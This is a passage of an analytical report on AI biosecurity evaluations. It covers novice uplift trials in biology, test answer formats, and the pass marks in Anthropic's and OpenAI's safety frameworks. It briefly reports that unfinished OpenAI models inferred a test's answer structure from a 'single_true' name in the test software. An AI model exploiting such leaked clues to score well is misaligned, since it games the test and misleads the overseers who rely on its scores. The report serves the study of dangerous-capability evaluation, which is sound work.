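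The specialists' scores may be more useful than the link. If the old threshold was based on specialists' scores, their open-ended scores can set the new one without a formula. A link is still useful when the threshold was not based on human scores, or when comparing new results with old ones from models that are no longer available. A developer that can run its latest model in both formats should do so rather than convert its score.

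## What either kind of score says about real help to a novice

Open-ended tests are closer to real use than multiple-choice tests, because a person who asks a model for help gets no list of options to choose from. Open-ended scores may therefore predict real danger better, but showing this requires evidence about people as well as models, because the danger described in safety frameworks is uplift, the increase in what a person can do with a model's help.

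A direct test would give each of several models, all with known scores in both formats, to a separate group of novices and check which format's scores better predicted how the groups did. Nobody seems to have run such a test. Two recent studies measured uplift in biology, one in a laboratory and one at a computer, but both let participants choose among several leading models. Each study therefore gives a combined uplift figure for several models, which can't show which format's scores better predict uplift. The studies do show how far a model's high score translates into better performance by the person using it.

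### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The materials were harmless. Participants received a goal for each task but no protocol, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

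The AI group could use models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, without the classifiers that normally block hazardous requests. The researchers chose these models because they did well on tests such as ProtocolQA and the Virology Capabilities Test. The group could also use GPT-5 for the last two weeks of the study.

The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three, compared with five of the 76 without.

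| Task | Internet only | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% | 1.05 |
| Growing cells | 55% | 69% | 1.25 |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% | 0.85 |
| Producing a harmless virus | 12% | 18% | 1.54 |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

None of these differences is statistically significant, though the difference in growing cells was close. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 80% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 62.5% of the other group. That difference is significant, but attendance may have depended on how well the work was going.

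The trial can't show that AI made no difference. For the main outcome, the 95% interval for the ratio of success rates with and without AI runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but both groups had far lower rates. If AI doubled the odds of success, a trial like this would detect it only about 36% of the time.

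After the trial, the researchers combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI most likely provides a modest benefit, but it may provide none.

A modest gain on each task could compound over a long project. If three tasks were independent and AI multiplied the success rate on each by 1.42, it would multiply the chance of completing all three by about 2.9. But the estimated multiplier for the three core tasks together was only 1.32, probably because AI didn't help people assemble DNA and people who could do the hardest task could usually do the others too.

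AI had a clearer effect on partial progress. Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps. For 21 of those steps, a larger share of people reached the step with AI than without it. People with AI also successfully grew cells about six days sooner on average.

A lack of hands-on skill doesn't fully explain why so few people finished. The researchers had expected growing cells to be hard because it depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy, yet more than half of the internet group managed it. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, so videos may have taught some of the skills that text couldn't. Assembling DNA was harder, partly because it required choosing the right fragments and reagents, which the models often got wrong. People with AI requested their first materials sooner than the internet group, but requested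 the correct ones at about the same rate. A written test could in principle detect this weakness in choosing materials.

### Novices at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports much larger gains on eight sets of computer-based tasks. Ten people, most with backgrounds in subjects such as English, film and psychology, spent two months answering questions, alternating between working with and without AI. Another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds, did longer coding tasks, usually one each, with or without AI. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, as in the laboratory trial, so the larger gains can't be due to newer models.

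After statistical adjustment, AI raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The paper calls this "4.16 times more accurate", but 4.16 is an odds ratio. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and an odds ratio exaggerates the increase in the success rate. For example, when AI raised success at growing cells from 55% to 69%, the success rate rose by a factor of 1.25, but the odds rose by a factor of 1.8.

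The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) repeats the 4.16 figure as a ratio of accuracy and suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for laboratory work. That is probably right, but the difference is smaller than the 4.16 figure implies. Measured by success rates, as in the laboratory trial, the digital uplift is about 3.5, with an interval of roughly 2.4 to 5.3. This overlaps slightly with the laboratory interval, which reaches 2.62.

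### Whether uplift depends on the format

The researchers don't compare uplift between formats. Four of their tests show how much it varied:

| Test | Format | Internet only | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Multiple response | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Multiple response | 10.4% | 41.3% | 4.0 |
| Designing DNA fragments | Coding task | 16.7% | 77.8% | 4.7 |
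| Long-Form Virology | Linked open-ended tasks | 58.2% | 53.4% | 0.9 |

The two tasks without answer options had the largest and smallest gains in percentage points. On another coding task, both groups scored zero. Novices with AI also did better on World Class Bio, the set of short-answer questions. The tests differ in subject, difficulty, time limit and participants, so the study can't isolate the effect of format.

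Long-Form Virology was among the most realistic tasks, with up to 13 hours of connected work, but AI produced no measurable gain. The researchers think this is because they gave every participant the published paper that describes the method, so the internet group didn't have to find the most useful source. Uplift depends on what people have without AI, which a model's test doesn't measure even when the answer options are removed.

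Answer format can also change measured uplift when the AI gives the same help. Suppose novices can answer 5.1% of virology questions without AI and 27.7% with it. If each question had four options and one correct answer, guessing blindly on the rest would raise those scores to 28.8% and 45.8%. The ratio would fall from 5.4 to 1.6, so readers need to know the format to interpret an uplift ratio.

The researchers also counted how many options each participant would have to select or deselect to reach the correct set on multiple-response questions. People with AI came closer on that measure too, so their gains on these questions weren't just a result of strict scoring.

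Novices used the printed statements for help, much as models do. One participant without AI worked through a pathogen question by eliminating wrong answers, which they called "much easier than trying to find the correct choice". Another asked a model to write out a procedure, then compared it with the listed statements. Neither method works without a list, and the study doesn't show how much uplift would remain if the same questions were open-ended.

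### Between the model and the user

Novices with AI beat specialists on three of the four tests that have specialist scores, but some of these leads are uncertain. On the virology test, for example, the novices scored 27.7% and the specialists 22.2%. The novices' score comes from roughly 60 answers, so its margin of error is about 11 points either way. The same ten people also gave all the novices' answers on the question sets.

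Models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help. On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, models alone scored 49.2%, specialists 32.5%, and novices with AI 25.3%. On LAB-Bench, models alone scored 60.5% and novices with AI 42.2%. A model's score can therefore overstate how well a novice does with it, even on a test that involves no physical work.

The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields. Novices with AI scored 27.8%, while the best model alone scored 21.1%. The researchers suggest that people add particular value on open-ended questions, but the evidence is weak. The test had only 18 questions, so the novices' score equals five right answers, and with four their lead would almost disappear. A few participants also found the questions online, and the paper describes the format as single-choice in one place and short-answer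 in another.

Users also changed the result in a larger experiment, *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025), in which people answered 396 MMLU questions by talking with one of two models. Across 7,336 conversations, the accuracy of the model alone did not predict the accuracy of the person and model together. The questions covered general subjects such as mathematics and physics, so the size of the effect may differ in hazardous biology. But both multiple-choice and open-ended tests normally score the model alone, so changing the format doesn't measure how well a person does with the model's help.

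A beginner with the problem in the yeast question might only type "my yeast isn't working". They may not know that temperature matters and may never have tried a second cup. An open-ended test removes the four printed answers but keeps the careful description of both cups, which already contains the main clue.

Hong and colleagues raise the same concern about laboratory tests. Specialists write the questions in technical language and include the relevant details, and developers use the scores to predict how much a model will help novices. A novice may not know what to ask or when an answer is wrong. In the digital study, people who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Deferring helps less when the models are wrong, as they often were about assembling DNA in the laboratory trial.

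Using AI more didn't clearly help. In the laboratory trial, neither the amount of AI use nor the number of uploaded images predicted success at growing cells, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. These participants had received four hours of training in using AI, though better training might have helped them more.

The next table lists things a novice has to do and whether a test result depends on them.

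| What the novice has to do | Multiple choice | Open-ended questions | Laboratory trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get an answer without a list of options | No | Yes | Yes |
| Decide what to ask and which details to give | No | No | Yes |
| Notice when the model is wrong | No | No | Yes |
| Do the work by hand | No | No | Yes |
| Keep trying after failures | No | No | Yes, for eight weeks |
| Find a laboratory and obtain materials | No | No | No |

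Removing the answer options changes only the first row. This is an improvement, because a model that can recognise an answer but not produce it will be less useful to a novice. The open-ended score may still predict uplift poorly for the reasons in the other rows.

### Which public tests are informative

In their 2025 analysis for Epoch AI, a research organisation, Ho and Berg consider the Virology Capabilities Test substantially more informative about biological risk than LAB-Bench or WMDP, because it targets tacit knowledge. They think WMDP often resembles a science quiz. LAB-Bench covers general biology research, and its ProtocolQA questions contain artificial errors that may not resemble the mistakes people make in a laboratory. Someone planning misuse could also look up the correct published protocol.

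Those weaknesses would remain if a developer removed the answer options. The questions in OpenAI's open-ended ProtocolQA still cover artificial errors, while the test that Ho and Berg rate most highly usually gives a list of statements to choose from. A developer would probably learn more about risk from a multiple-response test of practical problems than from an open-ended test of textbook facts.

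Ho and Berg also found that leading models had largely saturated LAB-Bench and WMDP by June 2025, but not the virology test. Models have since outscored every specialist on that test, although their scores are still well below 100%. The laboratory trial supports Ho and Berg's view that high scores are ambiguous, because its models did well on such tests, yet it found no significant gain in completed work.

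Tests that are easy to run can still help rule out danger when a model does badly on them. The digital study partly supports this use, because novices with AI seldom did much better than the best models did alone. If a model can't answer basic questions, a novice probably can't get the answers from it. However, a saturated test can't rule out danger from a strong model.

### How far the laboratory result applies

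The laboratory trial's clearest limit on external validity, the extent to which its result holds for other people, tasks and conditions, is the age of its models. They date from mid-2025, and leading models have improved considerably since then. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, because newer models, specialised biology tools and more experienced users could all increase the benefit.

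*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more from AI than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues found no clear sign that earlier biology experience changed the effect of AI on participants' success at growing cells. But almost all their participants had little experience, so the trial could hardly test this idea.

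Laboratory trials can also misrepresent a real attempt. Ho and Berg point out that a trial may overstate uplift if it uses simplified tasks or supplies equipment that an attacker would struggle to get, and may understate it if participants have less time or motivation than an attacker. Hong and colleagues' trial had features of both kinds, since it provided a laboratory and simplified some of the work but let participants study the tasks only during their daily four-hour sessions.

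More recent results are hard to find. In November 2026, the *Beam Model Technical Report* said its developer's laboratory trials were still at an early stage.

A trial comparing several models would need many more people than the roughly 77 per group that Hong and colleagues had. If 6.6% of novices succeed without AI, a trial would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate with a one-sided test. Each extra model would need its own group of about 250. Researchers could use fewer people by measuring how many steps each person completes, but they would then be testing whether a model helps novices get further, not whether it helps them finish.

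## The pass marks in developers' safety frameworks

Developers can't easily run an eight-week laboratory trial on every new model, so most decisions about safeguards start with test scores and a pass mark for each test. The frameworks describe dangerous abilities in words, and the numerical pass marks usually appear later, in the system card a developer publishes with a model.

### Thresholds in words

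Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explain the levels in the two companies' frameworks. ASL stands for AI Safety Level, a numbered set of safeguards.

| Level | Ability it describes |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, ASL-3 | Significantly helping people with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
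| Anthropic, ASL-4 | Substantially helping a state weapons programme with moderate resources |
| OpenAI, High in biology and chemistry | Giving novices meaningful assistance in creating known severe threats |
| OpenAI, Critical in biology and chemistry | Helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completing the whole engineering cycle without a person |
| OpenAI, Critical in cybersecurity | Discovering unknown security flaws in many well-defended systems and devising new attacks on them, with no human directing each stage |

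Because none of these descriptions contains a score, a change of answer format can affect only the evidence about whether a model meets them.

Both companies also treat their numbers as guidance. OpenAI calls them "indicative thresholds", and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 calls them "a useful reference point". Even if a model passes a rule-in mark, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer still decide based on all the evidence.

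### The published marks

The next table lists the main pass marks for biology. Anthropic labels only some of them as rule-out or rule-in, and OpenAI doesn't use those terms, so the last column is based partly on how each company used the results.

| Developer and date | Test | Format | Mark | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Long-form virology | Multi-step tasks without options | Below 50%; above 80% | Rule-out; rule-in (ASL-3) |
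| | Virology Capabilities Test | Multiple response | 22.1%, the expert average | Rule-out (ASL-3) |
| | LAB-Bench, four sets | Multiple choice | Human level on all four | Rule-out (ASL-3) |
| | 33 weapons knowledge questions | Open-ended, marked by people | Matching or beating experts on 27 | Rule-out (ASL-3) |
| | Planning trial | People's written plans, rubric | Up to 2.8 times the control score; 5 times or more | Acceptable risk; significant extra risk |
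| Anthropic, February 2026 | Virology protocol trial | Experts' written protocols, rubric | Fewer than 10% of possible critical failures | Rule-out (ASL-4) |
| | Creative biology trial | Experts' written reports | A significant gain and some full successes | Rule-out (ASL-4) |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Virology Capabilities Test | Multiple response | 31% | Rule-out (High) |
| | ProtocolQA | Short open-ended answers | 54% | Rule-out (High) |
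| | Tacit knowledge | Multiple choice | 80% | Rule-out (High) |
| | TroubleshootingBench | Short open-ended answers | 36.4% | Rule-out (High) |
| | Four prediction tasks | Numerical predictions | A separate mark for each | Rule-out (Critical) |

Anthropic and OpenAI use the same virology test but set different pass marks. Anthropic uses the average expert score, while OpenAI uses the estimated score of an expert who did better than 80% of the others. A model that scored 25% would pass Anthropic's mark but not OpenAI's.

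### How Anthropic used its marks for Claude Opus 4

Claude Opus 4's results in May 2025 were mixed. The model beat the expert average on the virology test, but so did the older Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Anthropic considered the test saturated. Opus 4 reached human level on three of the four LAB-Bench sets but fell well short on the fourth, which tests figure reading. It scored 83% on one long-form virology task, above the rule-in mark, and 72% on the other.

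In the planning trial, groups of 8 to 10 people spent up to two days drafting a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The consultancy Deloitte marked the plans against a rubric. People with only the internet averaged 25%, and people who also had Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%, 2.53 times as high. All participants made critical errors.

The ratio of 2.53 was below Anthropic's pass mark of 2.8, so the company could have called the risk acceptable. Instead, it decided that the result was too close to the mark to rule out ASL-3, and released the model with ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution.

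The caution was justified, because a ratio can't be measured precisely with groups this small. Anthropic reports an uncertainty of 13 percentage points either way on the internet group's 25%. If the true figure were 12%, the ratio would be about 5.3, and if it were 38%, the ratio would be 1.7. The upper mark of five times also can't be reached when the internet group scores 25%, because even a perfect score with the model would be only four times as high.

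The marks also demand different levels of ability, although most of them refer to experts. On the 33 knowledge questions, Claude Opus 4 did better than the experts on 17, roughly what one would expect from a model equal to an expert. Anthropic described this as well below the threshold of concern. On the virology test, equalling the average expert was enough to reach the mark. (Anthropic also considered the knowledge scores unreliable, because different people may mark the same answer differently.)

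### From question sets to trials with people

By February 2026, most of these pass marks no longer distinguished one model from the next. Anthropic left out tests that had already saturated, and its list of ASL-3 tests no longer included the knowledge questions or LAB-Bench.

| Test | Mark | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form virology, task 1 | Above 80% | 83% | 79% |
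| Long-form virology, task 2 | Above 80% | 72% | 90% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 22.1% | Above the mark | 48.3% |
| LAB-Bench | Human level on four sets | Three of four | Not on the list |
| Knowledge questions | 27 of 33 | 17 of 33 | Not on the list |
| Computational biology tasks | Lower mark on each of six | Clearly below on four | Above on all six |

The automated tests for ASL-4 were also largely saturated, so Anthropic relied mainly on trials with people and on expert red-teaming.

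In the virology protocol trial, PhD-level experts wrote step-by-step instructions for reconstructing a difficult virus, and a rubric listed 18 possible critical failures. Fewer failures meant more worrying help. Anthropic first set the mark at fewer than 25%, or 4.5 failures, then lowered it to fewer than 10%, or 1.8, after further analysis and expert advice. It thought the lower mark better reflected how hard it is to turn a protocol into laboratory work.

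People using Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical failures, compared with 5.6 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.4 for Claude Opus 4. None of these results reached either the old or the new mark, so the change hasn't affected any decision so far. But Claude Opus 4.5 came within about one failure of the old mark, and a somewhat better model could now pass that mark without counting as a warning. Anthropic's reason for the change may be sound, but the change would be easier to trust if the company had made it before scores came close to the old mark.

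The three averages are hard to compare because the groups had two days with Claude Opus 4, four with Claude Opus 4.5 and three with Claude Opus 4.6. The number of failures fell as the time increased.

Anthropic registered the pass mark for its creative biology trial in advance. Twenty people with doctorates in molecular biology had up to 20 hours to design new biological workflows, some with the model and some with only the internet. Those with the model scored about twice as high, but the expert graders didn't broadly rate any plan as highly creative or likely to succeed. With so few participants, the lack of a full success is weak evidence that the model can't produce one.

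### CB-1 and CB-2

Anthropic later introduced two levels specifically for chemical and biological risk. CB-1 is worded much like the old ASL-3 and covers models that could help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use known weapons. CB-2 covers models that could replace the extremely specialised expertise a well-resourced team needs to design and deploy new weapons. Anthropic already treats several Claude models as having the CB-1 ability, so the pass marks for helping novices now affect few decisions.

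In 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2. That conclusion is probably correct on the public evidence, but it depends heavily on the judgement of a few experts. They found that the model lacked strategic judgement and expert-level ideas, and that its technical advice was not well calibrated. There may have been fewer than ten of them, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons.

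Outsiders can't easily repeat such an assessment, and another panel might reach a different view.

An automated test of modeling and designing RNA sequences in the same assessment may have understated what the model could do. Human participants had two to three hours, while the model had two hours of tool use and a limit of one million tokens. If a higher token limit would have raised the model's score, a low score was poor evidence that it lacked the capability. Anthropic could check this by running the task with several token limits.

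Anthropic disclosed no outside assessment of Mythos 5.1's chemical and biological risks, although it gave outside reviewers a near-final version to examine other risks, such as autonomy. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, had worked with Anthropic on Claude Opus 4.6 and red-teamed it for a week.

### OpenAI's marks for "High"

OpenAI's use of expert baselines addresses a criticism of its earlier decisions. In 2024 the company rated o1-preview "medium" for weapons risk, one level below "high", and supported the rating partly with three multiple-choice tests. For the tacit-knowledge test, it gave no expert score to compare with the model's 69.1%. It also released the model before finishing a laboratory study that would have tested hands-on help directly.

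OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the missing baselines, which are 63% for the 80th-percentile expert and 80% for the experts' consensus. If the questions stayed the same, o1-preview had already beaten the 80th-percentile expert but not the consensus. Its score alone couldn't support a claim that the model was far from helping a novice.

OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent. It did the same with GPT-5 in August, even though GPT-5 had missed two of the pass marks. GPT-5 beat the expert baseline on the virology test, but it did not beat the one on ProtocolQA and was below the consensus on tacit knowledge. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence of the High ability and mainly wanted to be ready for stronger versions.

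GPT-6 Astra passed three of the four marks in September 2026, but only if refusals count as correct answers:

| Test | Mark | Score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

On the tacit-knowledge test, the adjustment raises Astra's score by 26.7 points, or 16 of the 60 questions, from well below the mark to well above it. Leaving those 16 questions out instead would give 38 correct out of 44, or 86%, which is also above the mark. OpenAI attributes most of the large jumps in its adjusted scores to safety training rather than greater ability.

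ProtocolQA, an open-ended test about common laboratory procedures, is the exception. Astra scores almost 9 points below the pass mark, even when every refusal counts as correct.

The Astra card also describes ProtocolQA's 54% baseline differently. OpenAI's earlier cards, including the GPT-5 card, called it the experts' consensus score, but the Astra card calls it the 80th-percentile expert's score. The change looks deliberate because the Astra card correctly labels the tacit-knowledge test's baseline as a consensus score. This makes the 80th-percentile reading more plausible than it seemed from the earlier cards alone, though OpenAI hasn't explained the change.

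These marks now have little effect on decisions, because OpenAI already treats its leading models as High and passing another mark triggers nothing new. The company is considering retiring the tacit-knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench because models may have saturated them. If it does, only the virology test and ProtocolQA will remain, and Astra passes only one of them. OpenAI says further laboratory studies with people might still overturn the High rating.

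### OpenAI's marks for "Critical"

OpenAI's next decision is whether a model has reached Critical in biology. In its tests for that level, the model makes numerical predictions, and software compares them with laboratory measurements. The tests have no answer options and need no judge to interpret an answer.

| What the model predicts | Mark | GPT-6 Astra's best result |
|---|---|---|
| How well variants of a gene-therapy virus assemble (rank correlation) | 0.600 | 0.528 |
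| How mutations change a human protein's function (R², the share of variation explained) | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| How well certain animal viruses enter cells (combined score) | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Which mutations appear as viruses and bacterial DNA evolve together (error; lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 |

OpenAI set the pass marks for three of the tasks using internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. It also used a simple statistical forecast to set the mark for the last one. These marks don't show how well a specialist would do. OpenAI calls them preliminary and says they are difficult to set.

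OpenAI is retiring an older Critical test whose format had a flaw. The model received five candidate proteins and had to work out which would bind to a target. Exactly one always did, but the model wasn't supposed to know that. OpenAI found that some unfinished versions of its models had inferred it from a name in the test software that included "single_true".

That clue effectively turns a multiple-response question into a multiple-choice one. If at least one protein binds, a blind guess at the exact set succeeds one time in 31, compared with one time in five when the model is told that only one binds. Guessing with the clue could therefore score about 20% without any knowledge of proteins, two-thirds of the 30% pass mark. Astra scored 0%.

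### Marks in cybersecurity

In assessing cybersecurity risk, OpenAI has relied more on the kind of task a model completed than on a percentage score. In August 2025, it judged that the GPT-5 models did not reach its High threshold for cybersecurity after testing them on capture-the-flag challenges and five simulated networks. Its main measure was pass@12, the chance of at least one success in 12 attempts.

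A numerical pass mark on that measure would be fragile, because one more success can change the score a lot. ChatGPT agent had failed one of the networks in all 16 earlier attempts, then succeeded once in 30 new ones. By the usual estimate, one success in 30 gives a pass@12 of 40%, and two give 65%. GPT-5's small reasoning model succeeded twice. OpenAI said the result didn't indicate significant risk, because this network needed little depth of skill and the model needed considerable help with the others.

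The same approach fits the Critical level, which OpenAI decided GPT-6 Astra had reached. OpenAI describes this level as the ability to attack well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance, which no score on a written test could show.

### What developers disclose

Readers can judge a pass mark only if they know what test it belongs to and how the developer scored it. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a reporting standard for chemical and biological question sets after consulting 23 experts. Under this standard, developers should state the number of questions, the answer format, the scoring method and how they checked the marking. They should also explain how the human test differed from the model's, and which results would rule a dangerous ability in or out.

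The standard covers only how tests are reported, so a developer could meet it with a poor test. If some details might help an attacker, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer show them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish that body's statement. Anthropic could do this with its CB-2 evidence.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For its open-ended ProtocolQA, OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23 and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19. None of the three published an example question or said concretely what evidence would have changed its conclusion.

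Anthropic published a pass mark for most of its tests but didn't explain how the marks combine, so a reader couldn't tell whether passing two of the tests, or four, would have led to a different decision. Reed and colleagues accept that developers may have good reasons to weigh the evidence as a whole, but ask them to publish an indicative list of worrying results in advance. Developers could still depart from the list.

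Their ratings required judgement, and all three had helped to write the standard, but they sent their assessments to the companies and considered the objections. The reports also date from spring 2025. OpenAI's card for Astra now gives the format, number of questions and mark for each of its four High tests, and explains how it treats refusals. It still doesn't specify how many passes would be enough.

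### Comparing a model with other models

A developer can also compare a new model with other models rather than with humans. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's biology and chemistry scores only with those of earlier Gemini models. That comparison shows whether the new model is better than the earlier ones, but not whether any of them performs close to the level of a specialist.

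Reed and colleagues added human scores to the same chart and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro beat experts on three of the six tests. On the other three, the difference could plausibly be due to chance. But Reed and colleagues acknowledge in the caption that the chart mixes formats on the virology test. Gemini picked one answer from a list, while the experts had to mark every correct statement, so the model's lead on that test comes partly from its easier format.

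Google DeepMind's framework does set its own levels, including the alert threshold for weapons risk that Gemini 3 Pro reached. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* instead compares the model's scores with those of similar open models. The reasoning is that a release adds little risk if people can already download something equally capable. This comparison works without a pass mark, but only if all the models take the test in the same format.

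### When the format changes

OpenAI has changed the format of two tests and replaced the human baseline both times. When it removed the answer options from ProtocolQA, it had 19 scientists take the new version. When it moved from single-choice to multiple-response virology questions in August 2025, it replaced the earlier human average of 40% with the experts' score of 22.1%. It later raised the mark to 31%.

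On the virology test, Reed and colleagues report that o1 and o3 both scored 59% in the single-choice format but 35% and 44% in multiple response, though the two sets of questions differ slightly. If OpenAI had kept 40% as its baseline, o1 would have appeared to fall below human experts when the format changed, although it beat them in both formats. The harder format also revealed a difference between the two models.

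Anthropic may have changed how it scores the second long-form virology task while keeping the marks at 50% and 80%. In 2025, it reported the task as "pass@5", which normally means the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds. In 2026, it reported the task as "max of 5", the best score from five attempts. Anthropic doesn't explain whether it changed the calculation or only its name, so Claude Opus 4's 72% and Claude Opus 4.6's 90% may not be comparable.

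Taking the best of several attempts can raise a score as much as adding answer options does. Claude Opus 4 averaged 45% on SecureBio's creative biology questions, but scored 81% when Anthropic counted only its best answer from 30 attempts at each question. Anthropic preferred the average for this test because an attacker wouldn't know which of the 30 answers was right.

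## Which threshold designs survive a change of format

OpenAI replaced the human baseline both times it changed a test's format. This is possible only when the threshold is based on human scores. Other thresholds use a fixed percentage, an older model's score, the ratio between the results of two groups of people, or the completion of a task, and each needs a different fix.

A threshold design survives a change of format if every model whose real ability is unchanged gets the same verdict before and after. Being right on average is not enough, because the design could still clear the one dangerous model. A design that survives can still be wrong, for example if its pass mark is so high that dangerous models fall below it in both formats.

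Nobody seems to have tested safety thresholds against this criterion, so the conclusions about each design come mostly from invented scores and the guessing formula. Published measurements support a few of them, mainly those about expert baselines and reference models. In the worked examples, the developer flags models that reach the threshold and clears those that fall below it.

### A fixed pass mark

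By the guessing formula, a model can score 80% on a four-option test while knowing only 73.3% of the items, because blind guesses on the rest add 6.7 points. If clues raise its success rate on unknown items to 50%, it can reach the same score knowing only 60%.

If the developer removes the answer options and keeps the threshold at 80%, a model has to know 80% of the items to reach it, assuming the grading is perfect.

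| The model knows | Four options, blind guessing | Four options, with clues | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70%, cleared | 80%, flagged | 60%, cleared |
| 75% | 81%, flagged | 88%, flagged | 75%, cleared |
| 85% | 89%, flagged | 93%, flagged | 85%, flagged |

The change of format changes the verdict for every model that knows between 73.3% and 80% of the items, and with clues the range starts at 60%. Marking errors can also raise the top of the range. If an autograder accepts 90% of correct replies and rejects 95% of wrong ones, a model has to know 88% of the items to score 80%.

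Adding options to an open-ended test has the opposite effect. A model that knows 75% of the items used to miss the mark of 80% and now reaches it. How much harm either change does depends on the claim that the test supports:

| Change, with the mark kept at 80% | Rule-out test | Rule-in test |
|---|---|---|
| Options removed | The developer clears models that the old test would have flagged | Some models no longer reach the mark, so the test fails to detect an ability it would have detected |
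| Options added | The developer can clear fewer models and has to test more of them further | The developer treats some models as dangerous on weaker evidence |

The top left cell is dangerous because the developer concludes that a model lacks an ability when only the format has changed. In the top right cell, a low score on a rule-in test should leave the question open. That cell becomes dangerous too if the developer treats the low score as proof that the model lacks the ability.

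A developer could ask experts to set a new pass mark. Sam, Millar and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Standard setting Very Short Answer Questions (VSAQs)*. In their study, 23 medical teachers each judged 50 exam questions, once with five answer options and once with none. They used the Angoff method, in which judges estimate what share of barely competent candidates would get each question right. The average of those estimates becomes the pass mark.

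The teachers who could see the correct answers set a median mark of about 61% with answer options and 50% without them. A typical teacher in this group lowered the mark by about 14 points when the options were removed. The teachers who couldn't see the correct answers set about 61% with the options and 64% without them, so they made no allowance for the harder format.

Even the better-informed teachers probably lowered the mark too little. The 1,417 students who took these questions scored 21 points lower on average without the options, so lowering the mark by 14 points would make the exam about 7 points stricter. A medical school would then fail some students who would have passed, and a developer with a rule-out test would clear some models that the old mark would have flagged.

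The teachers' allowance is close to what lucky guesses alone would justify. Correcting a mark of 60.65% for blind guessing among five options gives 50.8%, and their median was 49.95%. They seem to have made little allowance for clues or for working backwards from the options. (This could be a coincidence, because only 12 teachers saw the answers and they didn't discuss their estimates, as a real panel would.)

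A panel judging AI models would have a harder job than teachers judging students, because teachers have known many barely competent students and nobody has seen many models that only just have a dangerous ability. Models' scores also seem to drop more than students' do when the format changes, by 24 to 50 points on the medical and cybersecurity questions. Sam and colleagues suggest giving judges data on how scores differ between formats. A developer could do the same by showing its panel the accepted answers and several models' scores in both formats.

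### An expert baseline

If the mark is the experts' score, the developer can have experts take the new version. This repairs most of the damage, but the verdict can still flip if the model loses more than the experts do:

| | With options | Without options |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 78% | 48% |
| Experts | 70% | 55% |
| Verdict | Flagged, 8 points ahead | Cleared, 7 points behind |

The model lost 30 points and the experts lost 15. The model's extra loss of 15 points was larger than its 8-point lead, so it fell behind. A model that leads with answer options still leads without them if its extra loss is smaller than its lead. Without new expert scores, the developer would have compared the model's 48% with the experts' old 70% and concluded that the model was 22 points behind.

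Blind guessing can't cause a reversal like this, because it raises the scores of models and experts by the same formula, and whoever knows more still scores higher. The cause must be something that affects the two groups differently, such as clues, working backwards from the options, or an autograder that marks people's short replies more harshly than models' long ones.

The right verdict depends on the threshold. The open-ended verdict is probably closer to correct if a novice needs the model to produce the answer, but the multiple-choice verdict is also relevant if the novice only needs help choosing between candidate answers.

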